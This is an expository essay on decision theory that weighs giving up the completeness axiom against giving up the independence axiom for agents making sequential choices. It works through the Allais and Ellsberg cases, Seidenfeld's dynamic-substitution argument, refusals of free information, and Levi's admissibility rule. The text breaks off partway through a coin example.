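# Giving up completeness or giving up independence: which is safer for an agent that chooses over time?

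## Completeness, independence and choice over time

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome would be. For each option, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. *Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) gives the example of someone choosing whether to walk or take the bus to an appointment. Walking will certainly make the traveller a little late, which has a utility of −1. Taking the bus has a utility of 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If both are equally likely, the expected utility of the bus is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. This is higher than −1, so the traveller should take the bus.

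Few people have such numbers in mind, so the usual defence of the theory starts from preferences. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, called axioms, ranks options as if by expected utility. Much of the doubt is about two of these axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can rank any two options, and independence requires that a component shared by two options does not affect their ranking. In 1988 the journal *Economics and Philosophy* ran an exchange on which of the two to give up, if either. According to its *Editors' Note*, Teddy Seidenfeld would sooner give up completeness, Edward McClennen would sooner give up independence, and Peter Hammond would keep both. They argued mostly about what happens to an agent that makes several choices in a row.

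### The axioms

The options here are lotteries, which may have other lotteries as prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms, after the work that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
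- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a chance p of A, otherwise C, to a chance p of B, otherwise C. This holds for every C and every p above zero.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Continuity makes the utilities measurable. If an agent is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of its favourite destination and a 1/4 chance of its least favourite, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from the least favourite's to the favourite's.

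"Ordering" means completeness and transitivity together. An agent whose preferences satisfy both can rank all its options from worst to best, possibly with ties. Seidenfeld says his preferred alternative gives up ordering, and the part in dispute is completeness.

Whether rationality requires completeness depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists equate preference with choice, and on that view completeness holds automatically, since an agent facing two options will end up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, which an agent may lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many decision theorists require only that the agent could fill in its missing rankings without violating any other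 axiom.

A missing ranking differs from a tie, and slightly improving one option can show which of them an agent has. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a choice between an apple and an orange. If the agent is exactly indifferent, adding a penny to the apple makes it prefer the apple. If the two are incomparable for the agent, it may still have no preference after one penny, or even after many. Without some difference of this kind, an agent with missing rankings would behave just like one with ties, and the completeness axiom would have no practical content.

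To see the case for independence, suppose an agent prefers A to B and must choose between two lotteries that give C on the same rolls of a die. On the other rolls, one lottery gives A and the other gives B. If C comes up, the choice made no difference. Otherwise, the agent is better off with the lottery that gives A. Either way, it has no reason to want the lottery with B. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which the agent supplies its own probabilities, includes a closely related rule called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, when two options give the same result if some event happens, that result should not affect which option the agent prefers.

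### The Allais case

The economist Maurice Allais found preferences that seem sensible but break independence. Wlodek Rabinowicz gives a compact version in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (1995), a Swedish paper on Seidenfeld's argument. He lets X be $1 million for sure, Y a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, and Z nothing, and he sets the chance p at 0.11.

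Many people prefer X to Y because they would rather have a certain $1 million than run a 1-in-11 risk of getting nothing. Suppose instead that they get their choice of X or Y only with chance p = 0.11, and Z otherwise. X becomes an 11% chance of $1 million, and Y becomes a 10% chance of $5 million, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. Many of the same people now choose Y, because they will probably get nothing either way, and a prize five times as large seems worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

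No utility function fits both preferences. With the utility of nothing set at zero, preferring X to Y means that u($1M) > 10/11 × u($5M). Multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives 0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M), but the second preference requires the reverse.

Allais's own puzzle had four gambles. People chose $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and then made the same second choice as above. Gustafsson (2020) notes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* that those two choices alone don't violate some weaker versions of independence. An agent that also has a preference between X and Y does violate them, and the compact version includes that preference from the start.

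One reply is to describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million might be worse than merely getting nothing. If so, the two comparisons do not involve the same prizes, and the preferences do not violate independence. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, a theorist could excuse a violation of any axiom this way. The other common reply is to accept the preferences at face value and weaken independence, as several theories of risk do.

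### Unknown probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, unlike Allais's, leaves some of the chances unknown. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and someone will draw one at random. Offered a choice between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black, many people choose red. Offered a choice between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow, many choose "black or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests the opposite. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the two preferences together violate the sure-thing principle.

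Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, describes giving up independence as the familiar response to both puzzles. But Ellsberg's urn also tempts people away from completeness. To see how, suppose the agent declines to settle on one probability for black and takes two models of the urn seriously. In one, 15 of the 60 balls are black and 45 yellow. In the other, 45 are black and 15 yellow. If it values money in proportion to the amount, the bets have these expected values:

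| Bet | 15 black, 45 yellow | 45 black, 15 yellow | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $17 | $50 | $17 |
| Red or yellow | $83 | $50 | $50 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 | $67 |

An agent could rank the bets by the last column, which gives each bet's lowest expected utility across the models. This rule is called maximin expected utility. It ranks red above black, and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", which are the choices Ellsberg described. The ranking is complete, because any two numbers in that column can be compared, but it violates independence.

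The agent could instead use a unanimity preference, under which it prefers A to B only if A has higher expected utility under every model it takes seriously. The bet on red does better than the bet on black under the model with few black balls and worse under the other, so the agent prefers neither. It isn't indifferent either. If it were, adding even a cent to the bet on red would make it prefer red. But adding $5 raises red's expected value to $38 under both models, while black's is $17 under one and $50 under the other, so the agent still prefers neither.

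This treatment preserves independence. Adding $100 on yellow raises the expected value of the red and black bets by the same amount within each model, by $50 in one and about $17 in the other. Each model therefore ranks "red or yellow" against "black or yellow" the same way it ranks red against black, and by the same margin. The agent lacks a preference in the second comparison exactly when it lacks one in the first.

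A gap in the agent's preferences leaves open what it will do. *Knightian Decision Theory*, a 1986 paper by the economist Truman Bewley, drops completeness and assumes inertia, meaning that the agent leaves its status quo only for something it prefers. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that gives the status quo no special standing. An option is admissible, meaning that the agent may choose it, only if it has the highest expected utility of those available under at least one of the models. Under Levi's rule, both bets in each pair are admissible, so an agent may make Ellsberg's two choices or equally well the reverse ones.

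### Plans and decision trees

So far we have considered each choice on its own. A decision tree shows a series of choices, with squares where the agent chooses and circles where chance determines what happens next. A plan specifies what to do at every choice the agent may reach.

Rabinowicz puts the Allais preferences into a small decision tree. The agent first decides whether to wait or settle, and then an event E happens with probability 0.11. If the agent waits, it chooses between X and Y if E happens and gets nothing if E doesn't. If it settles, it gets $10 either way, plus $1 million if E happens.

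| Plan | If E happens (11%) | If it does not (89%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then take X | $1 million | Nothing |
| Wait, then take Y | 10/11 chance of $5 million | Nothing |
| Settle | $1 million and $10 | $10 |

At the start, the agent most prefers to wait and then take Y, which amounts to a 10% chance of $5 million. Settling ranks second, $10 ahead of waiting and then taking X. But if E happens, the agent will have to choose between X and Y, and it will prefer X. Researchers distinguish several ways of handling this conflict.

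A naive agent starts on the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will carry the plan out. It waits, intending to take Y, but takes X if E happens.

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by reasoning backwards from the end, then picks the best plan it would carry out. Here, it foresees that it would take X, so it rules out "wait, then take Y" and settles for the extra $10.

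McClennen proposed resolute choice, which means adopting the best overall plan and carrying it out, even where a later choice considered alone would go the other way. The resolute agent waits and, if E happens, takes Y. Philosophers disagree about whether it then acts against its own preferences. Rabinowicz, in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), describes the resolute agent as adjusting its preferences to its chosen plan.

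An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it adopted as long as nothing unforeseen happens. The naive agent in Rabinowicz's tree fails to do this, even though it held both preferences all along and knew the whole tree before its first move. Its case differs from the textbook example of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the sirens' song will change what he wants.

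A later choice is separable if it depends only on what can still happen, and not on past options or on branches that did not occur. Naive and sophisticated agents respect separability: once E has happened, they choose between X and Y as they would if offered the pair on its own. The resolute agent takes Y because it is following a plan whose appeal came largely from the 89% chance that E would not happen, even though E has now happened. So an agent with the Allais preferences has to give something up in this tree. The naive agent does not finish its best plan, the sophisticated agent never starts it, and the resolute agent violates separability.

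### What "dynamically safe" can mean

Writers mean at least four different things when they call a set of preferences safe or unsafe over time, and an agent can be safe in one sense but not in another.

The simplest requirement is that the agent never ends up with a dominated outcome, one that is worse than what another plan would have given it however chance turned out. The naive agent fails this requirement because it gets $1 million if E happens and nothing if not, while settling would have brought the same plus $10. A money pump also leads to a dominated outcome, through a foreseen sequence of choices in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gaps in an agent's preferences can make a money pump possible too. If the agent with two models of the urn holds a bet on red with $5 attached, it may swap it for the bet on black, since it prefers neither, and may later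 swap that for a plain bet on red. Each swap looks permissible, but together they cost the agent $5.

A second test is whether the agent ever pays to avoid choices or information. In a variant of Rabinowicz's tree, the option to settle is replaced by an option to pay $10 at the outset to lock in Y if E happens. The sophisticated agent pays, even though it could choose Y later for free, because it wants the 10% chance of $5 million and knows that it would otherwise take X. It would also pay to choose its prize before learning whether E has happened, because learning would change its choice. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never pays to avoid free evidence. Agents who depart from expected utility theory may, and the Stanford Encyclopedia does not confine the problem to those who give up independence.

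In this second tree, the sophisticated agent also does worse than if it had waited and taken Y, which would have brought the same prizes without the fee. Its defender can answer that the better plan was never feasible, because the agent would not have carried it out, and that an agent has no reason to regret passing up a plan it could not have followed. How convincing that answer is depends on whether one blames the first choice, which was sensible given the agent's preferences, or the preferences that made the better plan infeasible.

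Safety can also mean dynamic consistency, which requires that the agent never abandon a plan it has adopted. Sophisticated agents achieve this easily because they never adopt a plan they expect to drop, while resolute agents achieve it by committing to their plans. Dynamic consistency is therefore weak evidence of anything else about an agent, since the agent that pays $10 to restrict its own later choices is also dynamically consistent.

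The last and least obvious meaning is dynamic substitution, the principle that replacing a later option with an equally good one never changes whether a plan is acceptable. The sure sum that the agent finds exactly as good as Y must be less than a million, because the agent prefers a sure million to Y. The sum and Y are interchangeable when offered by themselves, but not within a plan that has only an 11% chance of leading to them. An 11% chance of the sum is worse than an 11% chance of a million, which the agent already ranks below the 10% chance of $5 million.

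An agent can fail this test without losing money, so it is fair to ask why failure should count as a fault. Seidenfeld's case against giving up independence depends on failure being a fault. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Katie Steele identifies the crux of that case as how an agent should model its own future choice between options when it is indifferent between them.

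## Seidenfeld's argument against giving up independence

An argument against the Allais preferences has to work even against an agent that plans ahead, because planning ahead is enough to avoid the most obvious losses. Rabinowicz leads up to Seidenfeld's argument with three decision trees. The first two are the settling and lock-in trees described earlier. In all three, the agent prefers X, a sure $1 million, to Y, a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers Y to X when it would get either one only if E occurs, which has an 11% chance.

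### Settling and locking in

In the first tree, the naive agent ends up with $10 less than it would have got by settling, whether or not E happens. Acting on the Allais preferences thus leaves this agent worse off by its own standards, so the preferences may seem self-defeating.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2008) uses a similar tree to show that Ellsberg's preferences can lead to the same kind of loss. The urn has 30 red balls and either 15 or 45 black ones, and the agent ranks bets by their lowest expected value. It can have a free bet that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or it can pay $1 for a flexible bet. The flexible bet pays $100 on yellow and lets the agent choose between red and black after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. The agent values "black or yellow" at $67 and "red or yellow" at $50, so it pays the dollar and plans to choose black.

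If the ball isn't yellow, the agent has to reconsider. Among the remaining balls, the chance of black is 1/3 under one model and 3/5 under the other, so the chance of red is 2/3 or 2/5. The lowest expected value is now $33 for black and $40 for red, so the agent chooses red. It ends up with "red or yellow" and has paid a dollar for a bet it could have had for free.

A sophisticated agent avoids both losses because it never starts on a plan that it expects to abandon. According to Rabinowicz, the naive agent mistakenly treats a series of choices as a single one, as if it could pick a plan at the outset and leave a robot to execute it. With such a robot, waiting for Y would have been the best choice.

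In the second tree, the sophisticated agent pays $10 to lock in Y, so its plan is dominated by waiting and taking Y for free. A defender of the agent can answer that the better plan was never feasible. Anyone who accepts that defence needs a different reason to object to the agent, and Seidenfeld's argument is meant to supply one. Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* similarly presents the argument as relevant to people who deny that sure losses matter.

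### The third tree

In the lock-in tree, an agent that pays has nothing more to decide. The third tree gives it a later choice whether or not it pays. The agent first decides whether to pay $10. If it doesn't pay and E happens, it chooses between X and Y. If it pays and E happens, it chooses between Y and nothing. If E doesn't happen, it gets nothing either way, and it has lost the $10 if it paid.

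| Plan | If E happens (11%) | If it does not (89%) | Would the agent carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start free, take X | $1 million | Nothing | Yes |
| Start free, take Y | 10/11 chance of $5 million | Nothing | No, it would take X |
| Pay, take Y | 10/11 chance of $5 million, less $10 | Loses $10 | Yes |
| Pay, take nothing | Loses $10 | Loses $10 | No, it would take Y |

Reasoning backwards leaves the agent with only two plans. One gives it an 11% chance of $1 million, and the other gives it a 10% chance of $5 million for a $10 fee. It prefers the second, so it pays the fee.

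Once it has paid, the agent is certain to regret it at some point. If E doesn't happen, it has lost $10 for nothing. If E does happen, it must choose between Y minus $10 and $0 minus $10, both of which are worse than either option it would have had on the free route. Rabinowicz calls this embarrassing, to say the least, but thinks the agent may be able to live with it. McClennen answers that the regret need not last, since the agent may go on to win $5 million. It would not have won that on the free route, where it would have taken the sure million.

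Seidenfeld's objection comes from a small change to the tree. Rabinowicz suggests that the sure sum the agent finds exactly as good as Y might be something like $600,000 or $700,000. Let it be $650,000. Now replace Y with $650,000 on the paid route only, with the $10 fee still taken off, and work through the tree again:

1. On the paid route, if E happens, the agent chooses between $650,000 and nothing. It takes the money, just as it would have taken Y.
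2. On the free route, the choice is still between X and Y, and the agent still takes X.
3. At the start, the agent therefore compares an 11% chance of $650,000, for a fee of $10, with an 11% chance of $1 million for free. The free route is better whether or not E happens, so the agent no longer pays.

Paying was the only acceptable first move before the change. It is now unacceptable, even though the change only replaced one later option with another that the agent finds exactly as good.

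### Dynamic substitution

The sophisticated agent's reversal in the third tree violates dynamic substitution, which says that such a swap should never affect whether a plan is acceptable. A plan is acceptable if the agent would carry it out and prefers no other plan it would carry out. Seidenfeld treats dynamic substitution as a requirement of coherence for anyone who makes choices in sequence, and the *Editors' Note* summarizes his result as a kind of sequential incoherence in agents who give up independence.

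The word "incoherence" may seem strong for an agent that has lost no money. If it is apt, that is because of how a sophisticated agent uses its later preferences. The agent relies on them completely to predict what it will do, and it gives up on taking Y on the free route only because it knows that it will prefer X when the time comes. But those same preferences make Y and $650,000 equally good, and the agent disregards this when it decides how much the paid route is worth. Its first move therefore depends on a difference that it will not recognise at the later choice, the only place where it could act on that difference.

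People who analyse decisions rarely follow every branch of a decision tree to its end. They replace the later part of the tree with a single figure, such as $650,000 in place of Y. In the 1989 *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, Irving LaValle warned that an agent that violates independence can't safely do this, because replacing part of a tree with an equally good sure sum may change which first move it prefers. He concluded that such an agent could trust its first choice only if its tree covered everything about the future that mattered to it. For an expected utility maximiser the replacement is harmless, since Y and the sum have the same expected utility and contribute equally to any plan that may lead to them.

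The third tree includes the idle option of taking nothing on the paid route so that the swap takes place at a choice. In the lock-in tree, the agent receives Y without choosing it when E happens. Replacing Y there would mean replacing one prize in a lottery with an equally good one, and an agent that rejects independence already denies that this is always harmless. In the third tree, the agent chooses Y itself. McClennen replied that moving the swap to a choice makes little difference, and that the principle begs the question against anyone who rejects independence.

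### How general the result is

Seidenfeld shows that every sophisticated agent that keeps ordering and violates independence will violate dynamic substitution in some decision tree, so the problem doesn't depend on the particular sums in the Allais case. When the prizes are sums of money, or lotteries over them, a short argument shows why.

Suppose the agent prefers A to B, but finds a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B. We can add money to B until the agent is indifferent between A and the improved version, B+. The agent prefers the lottery with B+ to the one with B, so it must also prefer the lottery with B+ to the one with A. It is therefore indifferent between A and B+ by themselves, but not between the lotteries that contain them. This step is unnecessary if the original violation of independence already involved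 two options the agent finds equally good.

The pair becomes a tree if the agent first chooses between two routes. One route has a chance p of leading to a choice between B+ and something clearly worse, and otherwise leads to C. The other is a fixed alternative that the agent ranks between the lottery with B+ and the lottery with A, such as the lottery with B+ minus a small enough fee. The agent takes the route that may lead to B+. If the later choice offers A instead of B+, the agent takes the fixed alternative.

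Several assumptions are at work here, and giving up any of them blocks this derivation:

- The agent's preferences satisfy ordering. Without completeness, we might keep adding money to B and never reach a point where the agent is exactly indifferent. Levi's rule allows for gaps of this kind.
- Money can make up for any difference between the prizes, and more money in one branch always makes a lottery better.
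- The agent cares only about the overall probability of each prize, and not about when or in how many stages chance decides. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, calls this assumption reduction and notes that it is a substantive one.
- The agent's preferences among the prizes stay the same as it moves through the tree.
- The agent plans by backward induction, and so trusts itself to choose rationally later. Rabinowicz notes a familiar doubt about this: in long trees, it means expecting rational choices even at points that only an irrational move could have reached. The doubt has little force in trees with two moves.

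The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agent's preferences don't change. An agent could have Allais preferences and still satisfy dynamic substitution if, after paying in the third tree, it came to prefer Y to $650,000. The two would then no longer be equally good at the later choice, so the principle would not apply to the swap. Rabinowicz, in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, describes dynamic substitution as a supposition of Seidenfeld's original argument, and says that Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of it later in the 1988 exchange.

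### Seidenfeld's own example

Rabinowicz says that his third tree differs from Seidenfeld's example, though both illustrate the same problem. Seidenfeld's later reply to Rabinowicz, *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility* (2000), has the clearest example of the kind of preference he has in mind. The agent in it is indifferent between two lotteries, a and b, but would rather have a fair coin decide between them than simply have a.

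The Ellsberg urn shows why an agent might want to violate independence. Suppose the agent ranks bets by their lowest expected value across two models of the urn, one in which black is the rare colour and one in which yellow is. A bet that pays $100 on black is then worth $17, and so is a bet that pays $100 on yellow. If a fair coin toss decides which bet the agent gets, then under either model the agent has an equal chance of a bet worth $17 and a bet worth $50. The toss is therefore worth about $33, so the agent prefers it to either bet.

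This agent now has a choice between $25 and the coin toss. If it picks the toss, it can bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, and it may decline either bet. It chooses the toss. Then a bet on black, which the agent finds equally good, replaces the bet on yellow after tails. The agent would now be betting on black however the coin landed. That is worth only $17 to the agent, so it takes the $25, and dynamic substitution fails again.

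In this tree, the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all behave alike, because the agent will want to carry out the best plan. None of them abandons a plan, pays a fee or takes a dominated option, so any fault here can't be a lack of foresight or willpower. Rabinowicz's version shows that the problem arises for the familiar Allais preferences, but it also involves a dominated plan and regret that is certain, which can make the agent look worse than the failure of substitution alone does.

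In the later paper, Seidenfeld concludes that if the agent keeps ordering and reasons backwards, its indifference between a and b cannot remain stable, and at some choices it will have to prefer one to the other. In the coin example, it might come to prefer yellow after tails because the coin could have landed heads and given it black. The swap would then be a change for the worse, but the agent's later preference would depend on a branch that did not occur.

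### Refusing free information

A related objection, which doesn't rely on dynamic substitution, is that agents who violate independence will sometimes refuse free information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of independence leads to such a case.

With the Allais prizes, the agent must choose between an 11% chance of X and an 11% chance of Y, and it gets nothing from either unless E has happened. Before it chooses, someone offers to tell it for free whether E has happened. If it accepts and E has happened, it will take X, so accepting amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million. If it declines, it will choose Y and have a 10% chance of $5 million. It prefers the second gamble, so it declines the offer.

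Wakker says the agent only has to foresee what it will choose, and need not approve of that choice in advance. He therefore does not have to assume dynamic consistency, which is so close to independence that the argument would then prove very little. He does have to assume that the information has no other effects, such as changing what the agent wants, making the decision less tiresome to think about, or frightening the agent. He concedes that this can make the argument look circular, since one could always blame a refusal of information on some side effect of knowing it.

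David Kelsey, one of the economists who commented on the paper, raised a harder case. Someone who may carry a gene that will kill them at around 40 might decline a free test because they don't want to live with the knowledge. Wakker answered that if the result affected neither the person's actions nor their well-being, they should be indifferent to taking the test. That seems right, but it also means his principle applies to few real decisions about whether to find something out.

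The agent also refuses less information than the phrase "aversion to information" suggests. Sobel pointed out that Wakker's case relies on both lotteries depending on the same event. If X and Y each depended on a separate event with a probability of 11%, an informed agent could take whichever prize had become available. It would then have an 11% chance of $1 million and a further 8.9% chance of $5 million, which hardly anyone would give up for a 10% chance of $5 million. Schlee proves in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* that complete information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance condition. In the Allais case, complete information would include whether Y will win, so the agent could take Y when it will and the sure million when it won't. This adds a 1% chance of $1 million to the 10% chance of $5 million, so the agent would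 gladly learn everything even though it refuses to learn only about E.

Economists have had much the same argument over Ellsberg's preferences. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that these preferences lead to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, including aversion to information. Their test of rationality is whether someone would stand by a choice after hearing it analysed, without learning any new facts. In their main example, the agent must bet on red or black, and the bet also pays out if the ball is yellow, whichever colour the agent picks. It can pick straight away or after learning whether the ball is yellow.

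With the two models of the urn, an agent that bets straight away chooses black and so holds "black or yellow", which it values at $67. If it first learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will choose red, for the reason given earlier, so looking first amounts to holding "red or yellow", which it values at $50. It would therefore pay almost $17 not to look. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who behaved like this should be embarrassed. They find this behavior especially odd because the usual reason for treating unknown probabilities differently is that the agent lacks good information.

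Siniscalchi replies that the two options differ in more than information. Betting straight away also lets the agent carry out the plan it now prefers, while if it looks first, it will choose according to preferences it now disagrees with. A person who picks an even chance of $10 over a sure $2 need not like risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. Similarly, an agent that chooses not to look need not dislike information. To find out whether it does, we would have to let it commit to a plan in both cases. An agent with complete and transitive preferences would then never be worse off for looking, since it could always commit to ignoring what it learned.

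Siniscalchi changes the example so that information is useful. The agent now chooses between "red or yellow" and black alone, and it can first look at whether the ball is yellow. Without looking, its best choice is "red or yellow", worth $50 under the two models. If it could look and also commit to a plan, it would choose black when the ball wasn't yellow and "red or yellow" when it was. This plan is equivalent to "black or yellow", worth $67. Without commitment, it would choose "red or yellow" whatever it learned, which is still worth $50. The agent therefore loses the $17 it could have gained from the information because it can't commit.

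Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away a packet of cigarettes, because reflection cannot remove a physical craving. But they argue that an agent constructs its own way of handling unknown probabilities and can revise it. Siniscalchi finds no principled distinction between the two cases. In his view, the preferences in question are those that remain after the agent has thought everything over, and a critic who still objects is expressing a personal taste for dynamic consistency.

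Siniscalchi is right that the refusal doesn't show a dislike of information, because the agent would look if it could bind itself. But his defence takes for granted preferences that make binding oneself valuable, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein were asking whether those preferences are reasonable. The defence also doesn't help against Seidenfeld. Replacing Y with $650,000 in the third tree changes the agent's first move without changing what it will learn or what it can commit to.

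Both versions of the charge concern agents whose preferences are complete. Wakker assumes throughout that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly set aside Bewley's incomplete preferences. When Kelsey asked whether a willingness to accept free information had further implications, Wakker guessed that it would not require complete preferences. He thought the agent could prefer one option to another whenever the first only added information, and choose freely between the options in any other pair. He did not attempt a proof, which would have required an account of how an agent with incomplete preferences chooses in a decision tree.

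## Why incomplete preferences seem to escape the argument

Seidenfeld also argues in his 1988 paper that an agent can give up ordering without falling into the same sequential incoherence. According to the *Editors' Note*, he claims this only for Levi's way of giving up ordering.

The coin toss between a bet on black and a bet on yellow shows why Levi's approach looks promising. The maximin agent ran into trouble when one bet replaced another that it found equally good. An agent with a unanimity preference finds these two bets incomparable, because each does better under one of the models, so dynamic substitution does not apply to the swap. This agent finds two options equally good only if they have the same expected utility under every model, and swapping two such options does not change the value of any plan under any model.

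### Levi's rule

Levi's rule allows only options that are best under at least one of the agent's models. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, gives an example with three options, where sums of money stand for utilities. The agent has no view about how likely H1 is, so its models include every probability from 0 to 1.

| Option | If H1 is true | If H2 is true |
|---|---|---|
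| G1 | $55 | −$45 |
| G2 | −$45 | $55 |
| R | $0 | $0 |

If H1 has probability x, then G1 is worth 100x − 45 and G2 is worth 55 − 100x. These values always add up to 10, so at least one of the gambles is worth 5 or more, and R is never the best of the three. The agent may therefore choose either gamble but not R. If only one of the gambles is available, the agent may choose R, because R is better than G1 whenever x is below 0.45 and better than G2 whenever x is above 0.55.

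No agent with a single probability could behave like this, since x can't be below 0.45 and above 0.55 at once. Levi draws the distinction between imprecise and indeterminate probabilities here. An agent with an imprecise probability is committed to one number but can't say exactly what it is, so all its choices should fit some single number, whereas an agent with indeterminate probabilities knows what it believes and has declined to settle on one number.

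The example also shows that the rule is far from a ranking, because pairwise preferences alone do not determine what the agent may choose. The agent has no preference between any two of these options, yet it is not permitted to choose R when all three are available. Steele, in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, is therefore right to describe Levi's theory as relaxing "at least" ordering.

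Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, counts this against the rule. Someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should presumably be willing to choose it from a menu of all three. Levi replies that choosing an admissible option does not commit the agent to judging it best. An agent that picks R over G1 has only declined to rule out the probabilities under which R is better, and under those probabilities G2 is better still. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, also defends this kind of menu dependence. He argues that when probabilities are unknown, a rational agent aims for robust choices, and that which choices are robust depends on the context.

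Bradley prefers a more permissive rule called maximality, which excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it under every model. Maximality allows R in the three-way choice. But tossing a fair coin to decide between G1 and G2 is worth $5 whether H1 or H2 is true, so it is better than R either way. This is an instance of a theorem that David Pearce proved in 1984. As Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane explain in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, if an option is best under no probability, some random mixture of the other options beats it in every state.

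Levi thinks such mixtures are usually not on offer, so he argues instead from an analogy with belief. Just as an agent should not judge a proposition true if it has ruled that proposition out, it should not choose an option that is best under none of the probabilities it has left open. He also objects that maximality ignores relevant information. If every payoff of the two gambles is $10 lower, R becomes the best option when x is between 0.45 and 0.55. Levi's rule then allows R, which it did not allow before, while maximality allows all three options in both cases.

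### Independence without a ranking

Unanimity preferences satisfy independence, and the proof is short. Suppose an agent prefers A to B exactly when A has higher expected utility under every model it takes seriously. Let p be a known chance above zero, the same under every model and unrelated to whatever the models disagree about. Under any one model,

EU(p of A, otherwise C) − EU(p of B, otherwise C) = p × [EU(A) − EU(B)]

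because the terms for C cancel. Since p is positive, the two sides have the same sign. The first lottery therefore beats the second under every model if and only if A beats B under every model, which is what independence requires.

The word "exactly" matters in this proof because unanimity has to be sufficient for a preference as well as necessary. Suppose a cautious agent prefers A to B only if A is better by at least 0.1 under every model. If A is better by 0.15, the agent prefers it. But a 50% chance of A is better than a 50% chance of B by only 0.075, so the agent has no preference between those two gambles, and independence fails.

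Maximin fails for a different reason. The model that gives A its lowest value may not be the one that gives the lottery its lowest value, so adding C can help one option more than the other. This is why mixing a bet on black with a bet on yellow raises the lowest value.

The algebra for preferences also works for Levi's rule, but the rule needs a version of independence that applies to whole sets of options. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane call one set worse than another if none of its members is admissible when the agent can choose from both sets together. Independence then requires that the worse set stay worse when the agent mixes every option in both sets with the same third option in the same proportion. Under each model, mixing multiplies every expected utility by the same positive number and then adds the same amount, so the best options remain best and the same options remain admissible.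 Seidenfeld and colleagues show that every rule of this kind satisfies the condition and that maximin does not.

*Decisions Without Ordering* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) suggests that models are not just one of many ways for preferences to be incomplete, chosen to make the proofs easy. Kadane and his colleagues start from the axioms for expected utility and ask what is left if gambles are only partially ordered, meaning that some pairs have no ranking. They keep independence, which they consider necessary to prevent a sequential Dutch book, a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

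When the utilities are given, they find that a partial ordering leads to a set of probabilities, and a preferred gamble has higher expected utility under every one of them. When the probabilities are given instead, it leads to a set of lexicographic utilities, which compare options on one measure and turn to the next only to break a tie. *A representation of partially ordered preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) extends the approach to agents for whom neither is given, and again arrives at a set of expected utilities. So an agent that gives up completeness but keeps the other axioms will have preferences that fit some set of models, whether or not it reasons with them.

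### The coin example

Seidenfeld (2004), in *A Contrast Between two Decision Rules*, compares Levi's rule with maximin. In his coin example, the agent thinks the probability of an event E is between 0.25 and 0.75. Bet A pays 1 if E happens, and bet B pays 1 if it doesn't. In bet D, the agent gets A if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. For any probability q of E, D is worth 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5.

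The agent can buy D immediately for 0.40, or it can see the coin first for free and then either buy D for 0.35 or take a sure 0.05.

It also has an odd effect on the agent's view of D. After heads, D is simply A, which is worth anything from 0.25 to 0.75. After tails it is B, with the same range. Whichever way the coin lands, a bet with a definite value becomes one with an indefinite value. This is known as dilation, and the maximin agent wants to avoid it:

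1. After heads, buying is worth between −0.10 and 0.40. The agent goes by the lowest figure, so it takes the sure 0.05.
2. After tails, buying has the same range, so the agent again takes 0.05.
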